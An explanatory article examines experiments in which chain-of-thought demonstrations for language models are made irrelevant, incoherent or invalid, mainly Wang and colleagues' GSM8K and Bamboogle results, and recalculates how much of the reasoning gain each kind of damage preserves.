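# Irrelevant and incoherent prompts as a test of reasoning in language models

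## What a prompt contains and what can be damaged in it

A prompt is the text that someone gives to a language model, and an irrelevant or incoherent prompt is one that a researcher has deliberately damaged. In an irrelevant prompt, some part is about something other than the problem. In an incoherent prompt, every part is on topic, but their order or combination makes no sense. Researchers compare how many problems a model gets right with the damaged prompt and with the original, because a right answer alone reveals little about how the model reached it. The model may have worked the problem out, reacted to a familiar phrase, or drawn on its prior knowledge, which is whatever it learned in training and can use regardless of the prompt.

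A language model continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for each token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. It can answer questions this way because an answer is a likely continuation of a passage that ends with a question. The model's only sources of information are its training and the prompt, so anyone can experiment on it by changing the prompt, even if its inner workings are secret.

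A prompt that poses an arithmetic problem can contain an instruction, demonstrations and the problem itself, but only the problem is required. For example, the problem might be "A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 of them for lunch and buys 6 more. How many apples does it have now?" The answer is 9. The instruction might be "Solve the following problem". Demonstrations are solved examples placed before the problem, such as "Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, so he has 11."

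### Prompting with and without steps

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this pair of problems to illustrate two ways of writing a demonstration. In answer-only prompting, Roger's question comes with the bare answer, 11. The model continued in the same style and gave a bare answer for the cafeteria: 27, which is wrong. In chain-of-thought prompting the demonstration also has a rationale, the written steps between question and answer: Roger starts with 5 balls, 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model now wrote steps of its own, 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and got the problem right. Such steps, when a model writes them before its answer, are its chain of thought. (The term "chain-of-thought prompting" also covers prompts that simply ask for steps and demonstrate nothing.)

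Eight handwritten demonstrations more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models, from OpenAI and Google, on a set of school arithmetic problems. The gain appeared only once models reached around 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with answer-only prompting. Even for large models, the gain was tiny or negative on single-step problems. On harder problems, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of that year, solved 15.4% with answer-only prompting and 48.5% with rationales. Damage to the rationales can reduce this 33-point gain.

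Wei and colleagues tested three cut-down versions of chain-of-thought prompting to see why written steps help. In one, the model wrote a row of dots as long as the necessary equation, which gave it room to compute without writing any reasoning. It did about as well as with answer-only prompting, and so did a version that put the steps after the answer. Writing only the equation helped on problems of one or two steps but hardly at all on the harder set. For these models, the gain therefore seems to come from the content of the steps rather than from extra length or a general reminder of relevant knowledge. Of 50 chains of thought that ended in a right answer, 48 were logically and mathematically correct, and the other two got there by coincidence.

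All of this concerns models that needed a prompt to make them write steps. Reasoning models, of which OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples, don't need one because their developers have trained them to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 model versions and settings without giving any of them demonstrations. It asked the ordinary models to think step by step but left that request out for the reasoning models, in line with OpenAI's prompting advice for o1. In 2022, the rationale in a demonstration was what got the model to write steps. A reasoning model would write them anyway, so damaging the rationale may do no harm simply because the model barely needed it.

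### The usual test bed

Most of the experiments use GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. In one, Beth bakes 4 batches of 2 dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people, and the question is how many each person eats (6). The collection suits damage experiments because people wrote the problems individually instead of filling in a template, so a model cannot get far by learning one pattern. Every problem also comes with a worked solution in ordinary language, which gives researchers steps they can damage.

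It also used to be hard. Cobbe and colleagues trained a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters on the problems, and it got 20.6% right, or 5.2% when trained to give the answer without steps. Extrapolating from their results, they estimated that a model would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters to reach 80% with this kind of training.

Models have since passed that mark by other means. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, treat GSM8K as saturated and list eight models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, that score between 96.0% and 97.8%. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) reports 97.0% on the full test set of 1,319 problems for both the Sonnet and the Opus models of Anthropic's Claude 3.5/4 family. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation more strictly than high scores alone, as the point where the best models are statistically indistinguishable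 and close to the highest score observed.

Some of the remaining errors come from faulty questions. Vendrow and colleagues say that 5% of GSM8K is faulty, but they discarded 26 of the 300 questions they checked, or about 9%. About half of models' errors on the original sample came from such faults. On the 274 questions they kept, o1 made two errors and DeepSeek-R1 made one.

A model that already solves 97% of the problems without demonstrations can gain almost nothing from good ones, so bad ones can barely lower its accuracy unless they actively mislead it. Damage to the problem itself can still lower accuracy substantially.

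### Surface cues and content

A surface cue is a feature of the text, such as a familiar phrase or format, that predicts the answer without anyone solving the problem. Suppose a cafeteria has 23 apples and buys 6 more. A model that adds whenever it sees the word "more" gets the correct total, 29, and so does a model that follows the story. Now suppose the cafeteria has 23 apples, 6 more than the school next door, and the question is how many the school has. The first model still answers 29, while the second subtracts and gets the correct answer, 17. Only problems of the second kind can distinguish the two models, and a test set may contain few of them.

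In *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022) tested whether a model relies on shared words when it decides if one sentence implies another. "The president was advised by the doctor" implies "The doctor advised the president". "The president advised the doctor" does not imply it, although it uses the same words. They trained RoBERTa, a model with 355 million parameters, on 16 examples of each kind of answer. It scored 98.7% when the shared words pointed to the right answer and 7.4% when they pointed to the wrong one. Guessing would have given about 50%, so the 7.4% shows that the model followed the shared words almost every time. RoBERTa is tiny by the standards of 2026, and its scores should not be applied to current models, but the reasoning behind the test does not depend on the model's size.

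Natural examples that separate cues from content are slow to find, but they can be made by damaging prompts. Kavumba and colleagues also did this, using questions that offer two possible causes or effects of an event. They shuffled the words within each choice, so that "She was certain she had the flu" became "She had was she the certain flu". RoBERTa still averaged 78%, against 50% for guessing. They concluded that the questions contained cues that survive shuffling. That seems right, but a shuffled sentence keeps its words and so some of its meaning, which means that some of the 78% may not come from cues.

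### Where the damage goes, and of what kind

In the basic test, the researcher damages one part of the prompt, leaves the rest unchanged, and compares accuracy with that of the undamaged, or standard, prompt. (Wei and colleagues use "standard prompting" to mean answer-only prompting.) Wang and colleagues, for instance, tested the model on the same 800 GSM8K problems with every version of the demonstrations and had it always choose the most likely next token, so random sampling could not explain a difference in accuracy. Interpreting such a difference is harder and depends first on which part of the prompt was damaged.

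Damaging the demonstration tests what a model takes from examples, because the cafeteria problem it has to solve is unchanged. Even if the demonstration about Roger's tennis balls contains complete nonsense, the answer to the cafeteria problem is still 9. If accuracy falls, either the model was relying on something the damage removed, or the nonsense misled it.

Damaging the instruction also leaves the problem solvable, but here the test is whether the model acts on the instruction's wording or would have done the same without it. A problem that ends in "how many apples does it have now?" shows that an answer is wanted, whatever text comes before it.

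Damage to the problem itself can change what the right response is. If a researcher adds a sentence about the price of pears, the answer is still 9, and the test is whether the model can ignore the addition. If the researcher deletes the number 23, the problem has no answer. The best response is then to say so, and a model that still writes "9" must have got it from somewhere other than the prompt, perhaps from having seen the problem in training. Counting right answers no longer works as a measure for such problems, because the researcher first has to decide what a right answer would be. GSM8K contains a few of them by accident. Vendrow and colleagues found one in which a farmer has ten stalls of cows and then divides new cows among "the twenty stalls".

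The kind of damage matters as much as the place. Here is Roger's rationale, first sound and then damaged in four ways.

| Version | Rationale for "Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3" |
|---|---|
| Sound | Roger starts with 5 balls. 2 cans of 3 make 6. 5 + 6 = 11. |
| Irrelevant | A bus carries 14 passengers. 6 get off. 14 − 6 = 8. |
| Incoherent | 5 + 6 = 11. 2 cans of 3 make 6. Roger starts with 5 balls. |
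| Invalid | Roger starts with 5 balls. That is 5 − 3 = 2 more than a can holds. 2 + 9 = 11. |
| Misspelt | Roger strats wiht 5 blals. 2 cnas of 3 mkae 6. 5 + 6 = 11. |

The irrelevant version has lost its connection with the question about Roger. The subject of the other problem in the prompt does not come into it: a sound demonstration about tennis balls is perfectly relevant in a prompt that goes on to ask about apples. The incoherent version has all the right material but uses the 6 before anything has produced it. (Wang and colleagues turn both notions into exact definitions, separately for the numbers and for the wording.)

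An invalid demonstration is easy to confuse with an incoherent one. The invalid one stays on topic and its steps come in a plausible order, but they do not lead to the answer; the 9 in the last step does not follow from the earlier steps. A reader who skims will probably not notice. Misspelling is obvious, but anyone who can correct the spelling can recover the whole rationale. If accuracy falls on misspelt text, the model has trouble reading it, but the fall does not show which parts of the rationale the model needs.

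The idea of damaging demonstrations to see what they contribute is slightly older than the work on rationales. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) studied tasks where the answer is a label or one of a few choices, such as whether a review is positive or negative. It tested six language models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 datasets with 16 demonstrations per prompt. Each model worked in two ways, predicting the label from the text or the text from the label. Replacing the correct labels in the demonstrations with random ones lowered accuracy (or, for the classification tasks, a score that gives rare labels equal weight) by 0 to 5 points for nearly all the models, and by 2.6 points on average in classification. In most set-ups, replacing the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere lowered scores by 3 to 16 points, and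 using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 when the models predicted the label from the text. The demonstrations therefore mattered mostly for showing what kind of text to expect and which answers were available. However, one model lost nearly 10 points in classification when every label was wrong, and Wang and colleagues cite later work in which the effect of correct labels varied with the task and larger models did learn the pairing of text and label from the prompt. A classification task also asks for only a single label, which a model may be able to supply from prior knowledge once it knows the options, whereas a rationale for an arithmetic problem contains numbers, wording, order and logic that a test with random labels doesn't examine.

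## How irrelevant and incoherent demonstrations are built, and what they did

In December 2022, Wang and colleagues separately damaged the numbers, wording, order and logic of rationales. Their results are hard to interpret without knowing how they built each version.

### The two components of a rationale

Wang and colleagues split each rationale into bridging objects and language templates. Bridging objects are the items a solver must work through to reach the answer, such as the numbers and equations in arithmetic. Language templates are the rest of the wording, with gaps where the objects go.

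One of their eight arithmetic demonstrations is about Leah, who has 32 chocolates, and her sister, who has 42. They eat 35, and the solver must find how many remain. The bridging objects are 32, 42, "32 + 42 = 74", 35 and "74 − 35 = 39". The templates are sentences such as "in total they had ___". The same split works for factual questions. To name Dambar Shah's grandchild, a solver needs to know that Dambar Shah was the father of Krishna Shah and that Krishna Shah had a child, Rudra Shah. The names are the bridging objects, and phrases like "was the father of" are the templates.

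A rationale's numbers are relevant if it starts from exactly the numbers in its own question. Its wording is relevant if it concerns the same people, things and relations as the question and works towards answering it. For example, a sentence about Patricia's hair is irrelevant to a question about Leah's chocolates, and a sentence about identifying a brother-in-law is irrelevant to a question about a grandchild.

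Coherence means that no step depends on something that only a later step supplies. The numbers are incoherent if "32 + 42 = 74" appears before the first mention of 32 or 42, and the wording is incoherent if it describes how many chocolates remain before mentioning any.

Neither definition requires the steps to be logically sound, so an invalid rationale can satisfy both.

### Four versions of Leah's chocolates

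| Version | Rationale, shortened | Answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Leah had 32 and her sister 42. In total they had 32 + 42 = 74. They ate 35, so 74 − 35 = 39 remained. | 39 |
| Invalid | Leah had 32 and her sister 42, so her sister had 42 − 32 = 10 more. They ate 35, and 10 + 35 = 45, so 45 − 6 = 39 remained. | 39 |
| No coherence | They ate 32 + 42 = 74, so 32 remained. Leah had 74 − 35 = 39 and her sister 35. In total they had 42. | 39 |
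| No relevance | Patricia will donate 19 inches of hair and wants 31 afterwards. She needs 19 + 31 = 50 and has 29, so it must grow 50 − 29 = 21. | 21 |

Wang and colleagues wrote the invalid rationales by hand. They kept the opening facts, which only repeat the question, and rewrote everything after them. The arithmetic in the new steps is correct, but the steps compute the wrong things. In the demonstration about chocolates, the rationale works out how many more the sister has, which doesn't help, and the last step uses an unexplained 6. In another demonstration, Jason has 20 lollipops, gives some to Denny and has 12 left. The invalid rationale adds 20 and 12, claims without grounds that Jason has four times what Denny has, and divides 32 by 4 to reach 8, which happens to be right. Seven of the eight invalid demonstrations end in the right answer. The exception, a problem about golf balls,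 ends in 37 instead of 33.

To make the numbers irrelevant, the researchers replaced 32, 42 and 35 in the rationale for Leah's problem with the random numbers 19, 31 and 29, then recomputed the later equations so that the rationale stayed in order and still added up. To make the wording irrelevant, they took a rationale at random from another GSM8K problem and put the original numbers into its sentences.

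To remove coherence, they shuffled the numbers, the sentences or both. This is more disruptive than putting whole steps in the wrong order, because the numbers no longer match their sentences. For example, "They ate 74" comes too early and is also false. The incoherent versions therefore contain false statements as well as a scrambled order, and either could lower accuracy.

The researchers made these changes only to the sound rationales, not the invalid ones, to avoid mixing several effects. The appendix mistakenly prints the same arithmetic prompt for two conditions, irrelevant wording and no coherence, which matters to anyone repeating the experiment. The model always chose the most likely token, so the same prompt should have produced the same score, but the reported scores are 32.8% and 23.1%. The researchers probably ran two different prompts and printed one of them twice.

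### Questions, models and scoring

Wang and colleagues chose two datasets on which rationales help a lot: GSM8K and Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions, such as the one about Dambar Shah, that require combining facts. They used all of Bamboogle but, to save money, only 800 random problems from GSM8K. For arithmetic, they used Wei and colleagues' demonstrations, lightly edited so that every rationale began with the facts from the question. The editing barely changed accuracy, which was 48.1% before and 48.5% after.

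The main model was text-davinci-002. The other models tested were its successor text-davinci-003, Google's PaLM, and Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on many tasks, including arithmetic and factual questions with the steps written out. All four date from 2022. The original GPT-3 was unsuitable because it gained little from rationales.

The final answer is a crude measure of a chain of thought, because a model gets no credit if it slips only in the last step and full credit if it reaches the right number by bad reasoning. The researchers therefore also scored the bridging objects that the model had to derive, which on Leah's problem would be 74 and 39. Recall is the share of these objects that appear in the model's steps, so a model that wrote "32 + 42 = 74" and then "74 − 35 = 41" would score one half. They also report F1, which combines recall with precision,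 the share of the model's derived numbers that were needed.

For GSM8K, the researchers took the required numbers from its worked solutions. They compared individual numbers rather than whole equations, because a model may write "5 plus 3 is 8" where the solution has "5 + 3 = 8". Correct numbers could in principle appear in nonsensical sentences, so they also read 20 outputs from each condition that produced steps. Wherever a number was right, the sentence around it was right too.

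### Accuracy and the share of the gain kept

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in per cent. The figures in brackets are the share of the gain kept, explained below.

| Model | Answer-only | Standard | Invalid | No coherence | No relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 15.4 | 48.5 | 39.5 (73%) | 23.1 (23%) | 11.0 (−13%) |
| text-davinci-003 | 15.2 | 54.5 | 51.5 (92%) | 31.0 (40%) | 16.2 (3%) |
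| PaLM | 15.0 | 37.0 | 31.8 (76%) | 24.1 (41%) | 16.4 (6%) |
| Flan-PaLM | 21.8 | 63.8 | 64.4 (101%) | 64.2 (101%) | 64.5 (102%) |

Three of the models show the same order. Invalid steps cost them something, incoherent ones much more, and irrelevant ones nearly everything or, for text-davinci-002, more than everything. Flan-PaLM did equally well with all of them. (With 800 questions, chance alone moves a score by a point or two, so the small differences in its row mean nothing.)

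Wang and colleagues report that the model keeps over 80–90% of its performance when the demonstrations contain invalid steps. They divide the damaged score by the standard score, which gives 81% for text-davinci-002's answers (39.5 / 48.5) and 91% for F1 on its intermediate numbers (43.9 / 48.3). This ratio uses zero as its baseline, but the model got 15.4% right from demonstrations with no rationale, which is already 32% of the standard score. The ratio counts those answers as if the invalid rationales had produced them. By the same calculation, the model keeps 23% of its performance with irrelevant rationales, although it scored higher with no rationale.

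The share of the gain kept starts from the answer-only score instead:

share of the gain kept = (damaged − answer-only) / (standard − answer-only)

For invalid steps this is (39.5 − 15.4) / (48.5 − 15.4), or 24.1 / 33.1, about 73%. Invalid rationales therefore provided most of the benefit of sound ones, which is still surprising, but they lost more than a quarter of it. Incoherent rationales kept about 23%, and irrelevant ones did harm, at −13%. The intermediate numbers can only be compared by the plain ratio, because a model that gives bare answers writes no steps to score.

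Disorder did less damage on Bamboogle, where answers are scored by F1, which gives partial credit when some of the words match. Text-davinci-002 scored 20.6 with answer-only prompting, 45.2 with the standard prompt, 39.4 with invalid steps, 33.8 with no coherence and 23.9 with no relevance. The last three prompts kept about 76%, 54% and 13% of the standard prompt's gain over answer-only prompting. Disordered sentences about who fathered whom may be easier to correct than disordered sums, or the task may depend less on the steps.

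### Damaging the numbers or the wording alone

The versions with no coherence or no relevance damage both components. Wang and colleagues also damaged one component at a time, with these accuracies on GSM8K:

| Damage | Leah's rationale, shortened | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 32 + 42 = 74 in total; they ate 35, so 74 − 35 = 39 remained | 48.5 | 54.5 | 37.0 |
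| Numbers disordered | Leah had 32 + 42 = 74, her sister 32; 74 − 35 = 39 in total; they ate 35, so 42 remained | 35.8 | 50.4 | 33.5 |
| Numbers irrelevant | 19 + 31 = 50 in total; they ate 29, so 50 − 29 = 21 remained | 27.5 | 47.2 | 21.2 |
| Wording disordered | They ate 32, so 42 remained; Leah had 32 + 42 = 74, her sister 35; 74 − 35 = 39 in total | 25.8 | 41.9 | 21.9 |
| Wording irrelevant | Patricia needs 32 + 42 = 74 inches of hair and has 35, so it must grow 74 − 35 = 39 | 32.8 | 51.8 | 20.4 |

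Irrelevant numbers lowered performance more than disordered ones in all three models. For text-davinci-002, the drops were 21 and 13 points respectively. When the demonstrations contained irrelevant numbers, that model's steps used fewer than 60% of the numbers and names in the question it had to answer, compared with around 80% in the other conditions, which may explain the larger drop. It seems to have learned from the demonstrations that a solution need not start from the figures given.

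The numbers hardly matter as long as the question and rationale agree. In *What makes Chain-of-Thought Prompting Effective?*, Madaan, Hermann and Yazdanbakhsh (2023) replaced the numbers in both parts of the demonstrations with Greek letters, so that α cars and β more cars made λ cars. PaLM-62B scored 25.7% on GSM8K with these demonstrations, against 27.4% with ordinary numbers and 10.1% with answer-only prompting, so it kept about 90% of the gain. Using fractions, such as 5.5 toys, did not lower the score (28.2%). Wang and colleagues' substitution therefore removes the match between a question and its solution.

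Disorder in the wording does great damage. It lowered text-davinci-002's score by almost 23 points, text-davinci-003's by nearly 13 and PaLM's by 15. This is probably because a model writes from left to right. Shuffled sentences often open with the result ("they ate 32, so 42 remained"), and a model that adopts this order has to state a result before it has worked anything out. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that the gain disappeared when they put the steps after the answer.

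Madaan and colleagues report a similar case on another task, in which the model judges whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible. They rewrote the rationales in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars* ("A basketball player, Jamal Murray is"), which led the model to name the sport before identifying the player. Accuracy fell from 93.7% to 68.3%, slightly below the 71.1% of answer-only prompting. With the same style, accuracy on arithmetic fell by only about 4 points, perhaps because the equations stayed at the end.

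Some theoretical work also suggests that coherence matters. In *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought*, Cui, He and colleagues (2025) show mathematically that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, corrects errors better when it draws on its earlier steps than when it treats each step as a separate task. This result concerns the chain that the model writes, so it bears only indirectly on the order of steps in a demonstration.

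The effects of irrelevance and incoherence also combine differently. For text-davinci-002, irrelevant numbers lowered the score by 21.0 points, irrelevant wording by 15.7, and both together by 37.5, close to the sum of 36.7. Shuffling the numbers lowered it by 12.7 points, shuffling the wording by 22.7, and shuffling both by only 25.4, well below the sum of 35.4. This makes sense because moving either component already separates the numbers from their sentences, so moving the other does less additional damage.

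These results vary by model and task. Irrelevant wording hardly affected text-davinci-003 but lowered PaLM's score by 17 points. On Bamboogle, the result for bridging objects also reversed with PaLM, which scored 25.7 with disordered names and 47.7 with irrelevant ones. Wang and colleagues suggest differences in training and size as possible causes but did not test them.

Removing a component also shows what it contributes. In Madaan and colleagues' tests, PaLM-62B reached 21.5% with rationales that had the equations removed, but only 10.0% with bare equations, no better than with answer-only prompting. *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning* (Ye, Iyer and colleagues, 2022) reports a milder result for text-davinci-002, which scored 57.5% with full rationales, 45.5% with bare equations and 26.5% with answers only. The wording helped both models, but the stronger one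 could apparently supply much of it itself.

### Do demonstrations only set a format?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned little from the demonstrations about how to reason. They attribute that ability to the original training, and think the demonstrations mainly showed the models that the output should have several steps, in order and about the question.

Flan-PaLM is the best evidence for this. Its accuracy stayed at 64% to 65% even when every demonstration answered a question about chocolates with a calculation about hair, but fell to 21.8% when the demonstrations gave only answers. The demonstrations apparently affected Flan-PaLM only by showing whether to write steps. It could already solve such problems because Google had trained it on them. However, the experiment includes no run without demonstrations. Answer-only demonstrations prompt a model to skip the steps,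 so Flan-PaLM might have scored well above 21.8% with no demonstrations.

The outputs of text-davinci-002 support the same reading. After invalid demonstrations, its chains of thought looked like those it wrote after valid ones. When its answer was right, its steps were almost always valid too, and it can't have copied them from the prompt. The improvement from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 also fits this reading. The newer model lost only 3 points when the demonstrations had invalid steps, and its F1 on the intermediate numbers was as good as with the standard prompt (53.5 against 53.1).

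Flan-PaLM's results may not generalise, because it had practised the task until it no longer needed examples, so its results can't show what examples do for a model that needs them. "Format" would also need a very broad meaning to explain the results from the other three models. The irrelevant rationale about Patricia has the right format in any ordinary sense, with short sentences, correct equations and a closing statement of the answer, yet text-davinci-002 did worse with it than with no rationale. The paper does count relevance and order as part of what the demonstrations convey, but that in effect broadens its claim from the models learning a format to their learning everything except the logic.

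Demonstrations can also do without correct logic more easily when the model can tell what the task is. A GSM8K problem makes the task clear, but when the model must judge whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible, "plausible" could mean several things, and only the demonstrations show that player and activity must belong to the same sport. When Madaan and colleagues assigned players and activities to the wrong sports in the demonstrations, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 46.0%, far below answer-only prompting. On a number-sorting task, accuracy rose from 60.6% to 64.8% when the demonstrations put some numbers in the wrong order. Madaan and colleagues concluded that a model mainly learns from demonstrations what to do rather than how to do it, and that errors matter when they obscure the task. This is close to the view of Wang and colleagues, but adds that arithmetic word problems are a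 favourable case for that view.

### Sound and invalid steps compared question by question

Wang and colleagues go further and say there is only a low chance of any systematic difference between sound and invalid demonstrations. Their own figures count against this. On 604 of the 800 GSM8K problems, text-davinci-002 was right with both prompts or wrong with both. Wang and colleagues stress the 62 problems it got right only with the invalid prompt, but it got 134 right only with the standard one.

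If the two prompts were equally good, each of the 196 disagreements would be like a fair coin toss, and the standard prompt would be expected to win 98, with a standard deviation of 7. It won 134, which is 36 more than expected and over five standard deviations away. A fair coin would produce a result this lopsided less than once in a million tries. The invalid prompt's 62 wins are not surprising, because almost any change to a prompt, even from one sound prompt to another, turns some borderline answers from wrong to right and others from right to wrong.

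The same calculation gives a different result for Bamboogle. The prompts disagreed on 20 questions, with the standard prompt right on 14 and the invalid one right on 6. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine, so chance is a reasonable explanation. The 3-point gap for text-davinci-003 on GSM8K could also be due to chance. It amounts to 24 problems, and if the prompts again disagreed on 196, the split would be 110 to 86. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

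Wang and colleagues had another reason for their view. They read 20 outputs that were wrong only with the invalid prompt and 20 that were wrong only with the standard one, and sorted the mistakes. With the invalid prompt there were 4 calculation errors, 7 missing steps and 9 misunderstandings of the problem. With the standard prompt there were 4, 5 and 11. The model therefore seems to have made the same kinds of mistake with both prompts, but it could still have made them more often with the invalid one, and the paired count shows that it did.

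It is less certain how much of the 9-point loss comes from the invalid logic. The researchers wrote only one set of invalid rationales, and one of its eight answers was wrong. Wei and colleagues found that accuracy varies with who writes the rationales and which examples they use, even when all the rationales are sound. The coin calculation shows that these two prompts differ for this model, but not how large the loss would be with another writer's invalid steps.

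### Wrong answers in the demonstrations

Replacing the numbers in a rationale also makes its final answer wrong. The question about Leah still contains 32, 42 and 35, but the rationale ends in 21. All eight arithmetic demonstrations with irrelevant numbers have wrong answers, as do all eight with no relevance at all, while the incoherent versions all keep the right answer. Wrong answers may therefore cause part of the harm that irrelevance appears to cause.

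In Wang and colleagues' results, irrelevance appears to do harm even without a wrong answer. Leah's rationale with irrelevant wording and the original numbers still ends in 39, yet that condition lowered text-davinci-002's score by almost 16 points. On Bamboogle, two of the four invalid demonstrations end in the wrong answer (in one, the founder of the Versus fashion line dies of intoxication, when in fact he was shot), but the model still kept about three quarters of the gain, so wrong answers can't have been ruinous there.

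Other experiments altered the answers more directly, and their results conflict. Ye and colleagues used the same Leah demonstration but changed the sum to 32 + 42 = 62, so that the answer became 27. With relevant rationales containing false sums like this, text-davinci-002 got 16.5% of GSM8K problems right, compared with 57.5% for correct rationales and 26.5% for answer-only prompting. It did better, at 34.5%, with irrelevant rationales taken from other demonstrations. The three weaker models they tested did better with false sums (10% to 18.5%) than with irrelevant rationales (1% to 3%).

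Madaan and colleagues also used false equations, such as 3 + 2 = 7 followed by "7 cars" as the answer. With these, PaLM-62B scored 24.4%, 3 points below the standard prompt, and kept about 83% of the gain. They describe their results as consistent across the models they tried, including text-davinci-002, so a difference between models may not explain the conflict with Ye and colleagues. The safest conclusion is that wrong answers can be very harmful or nearly harmless, depending on details that nobody has isolated. It is therefore unclear how much they contributed to the 11.0% for irrelevant demonstrations. The experiment did not include a version of Patricia's rationale with the new numbers but a final "39", which would have helped to separate the two effects.

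*When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports that altering demonstrations can substantially lower accuracy, particularly in smaller models and on harder tasks, even when the altered demonstrations are still correct examples of the task.

### When the model copies the damage

Wang and colleagues read 20 of text-davinci-002's outputs from the condition with no relevance. In 15, the model wrote about something other than the problem, often cats and dogs or passengers on buses, which the researchers suspect are common subjects of arithmetic in the training text. In the condition with disordered wording, 14 of 20 outputs were also disordered in their wording.

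The low scores may reflect imitation of the prompt. The irrelevant prompt presents eight questions, each followed by the solution to a different problem. A model that continues text by picking up its pattern should do the same for the ninth question, and its answer will then almost certainly be marked wrong, even if it could have solved the problem. Imitation also explains how the score could fall below that of answer-only prompting, since bare answers don't teach the model to answer a different question.

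A rough calculation suggests that imitation could account for nearly all of the loss in accuracy. If a quarter of all outputs stayed on topic, as 5 of the 20 did, and the rest were always wrong, then an overall accuracy of 11.0% means that about 44% of the on-topic outputs were right, not far from the standard prompt's 48.5%. Twenty outputs are far too few to trust this figure, but counting on-topic answers separately would be an easy test.

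The same calculation underestimates accuracy for disordered wording. If only the orderly outputs, 6 in 20, could be right, and they were right as often as outputs from the standard prompt, accuracy would have been about 15%, but it was 25.8%. Some of the disordered chains of thought must have ended in the right answer, so copying the disorder made the problems harder but not impossible.

The view that the models took little from the demonstrations does not easily explain why they copied the change of subject and the jumbled order. They did not copy the invalid logic, though, and Wang and colleagues point out that a model that treated invalid reasoning as the task would have had to produce some. The invalid logic may have lacked a consistent pattern to copy. The eight invalid rationales each make a different mistake, such as comparing the sisters' shares or inventing a ratio, whereas the irrelevant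 ones all follow the single rule of solving a different problem. Demonstrations that made the same logical mistake every time would be a fairer test of whether models pick up bad reasoning.

Flan-PaLM copied almost nothing from the irrelevant demonstrations. Its steps contained 70.7% of the intermediate numbers that the problems required, compared with 72.2% under the standard prompt. For text-davinci-002, the figure fell from 43.9% to 9.6%.

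## Whether newer models still depend on the demonstrations

Critics objected that the early experiments with invalid demonstrations used only a few easy tasks: GSM8K, Bamboogle and two tests of common sense. GSM8K was not easy for models in 2022, when text-davinci-002 solved under half of it with valid demonstrations. The concern is still reasonable, because a model might solve familiar kinds of problem with invalid demonstrations but need valid ones for unfamiliar kinds.

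### Invalid demonstrations on harder tasks

In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which the best published model had scored no better than the average human rater. The tasks include evaluating logical expressions, working out dates and following directions, and each has roughly 200 to 250 questions.

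One study compared answer-only prompting with sound and invalid rationales, using three demonstrations per task. In one demonstration, the task is to evaluate "not ((not not True))". In the sound rationale, the inner pair of "not"s cancels out, leaving "not True", or False. The invalid rationale drops one "not" on the grounds that English does not permit multiple negatives, drops another "by the same logic" and also arrives at "not True". In a question about dates, the invalid rationale is that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, today is 11/12/2018. All the invalid rationales end in the right answer, so any drop in performance can't be due to wrong answers in the demonstrations.

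The researchers had the resources to test only one model. They chose Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, because earlier data showed that it gained more from rationales on these tasks than InstructGPT or PaLM did. On average, Codex did best with sound rationales, slightly worse with invalid ones and worst with answers without rationales. The paper shows these averages only in a plot, so the share of the gain that remains with invalid rationales can't be calculated. The ranking varied a great deal from task to task. Most of the gain from sound rationales came from the algorithmic tasks, while on the language tasks they helped little or hurt performance, so the average reflects fewer than 23 informative tasks.

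While preparing the prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues found errors in three of the published "sound" ones. One rationale changed −41 to −61 without explanation, then multiplied −61 by −3 and gave the result as 123, which is the correct answer to the problem but the wrong product. Another gave the wrong coordinates for a walker. The third error was a misspelt name, "Vine" for "Vina", rather than a flaw in logic. The original authors confirmed all three. Codex's scores with the corrected prompts closely matched the published ones on every task except word sorting, so the errors seem to have had little effect on its performance.

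These results answer the objection about the range of tasks, at least for Codex and invalid logic. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test irrelevant or incoherent rationales, which had reduced performance far more than invalid logic in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

### The steps shown and the steps written

Even if a model hardly needs correct steps in the demonstration, it may need the steps it writes itself. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, separated the two with a shift cipher, a code that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". The prompt described the cipher and gave one demonstration. When the demonstration showed only the decoded word, GPT-4 decoded no words correctly for most shifts. When the demonstration also showed the letter-by-letter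 decoding, GPT-4 averaged 32% accuracy.

The researchers then introduced errors into the demonstration. In one version, they replaced each decoded letter with a random one, so the steps produced w, a, b and i but the demonstration still concluded "stay". In another, the description gave a shift of 13 while the demonstration used 14 throughout. GPT-4 did about as well with either flawed demonstration as with the correct one.

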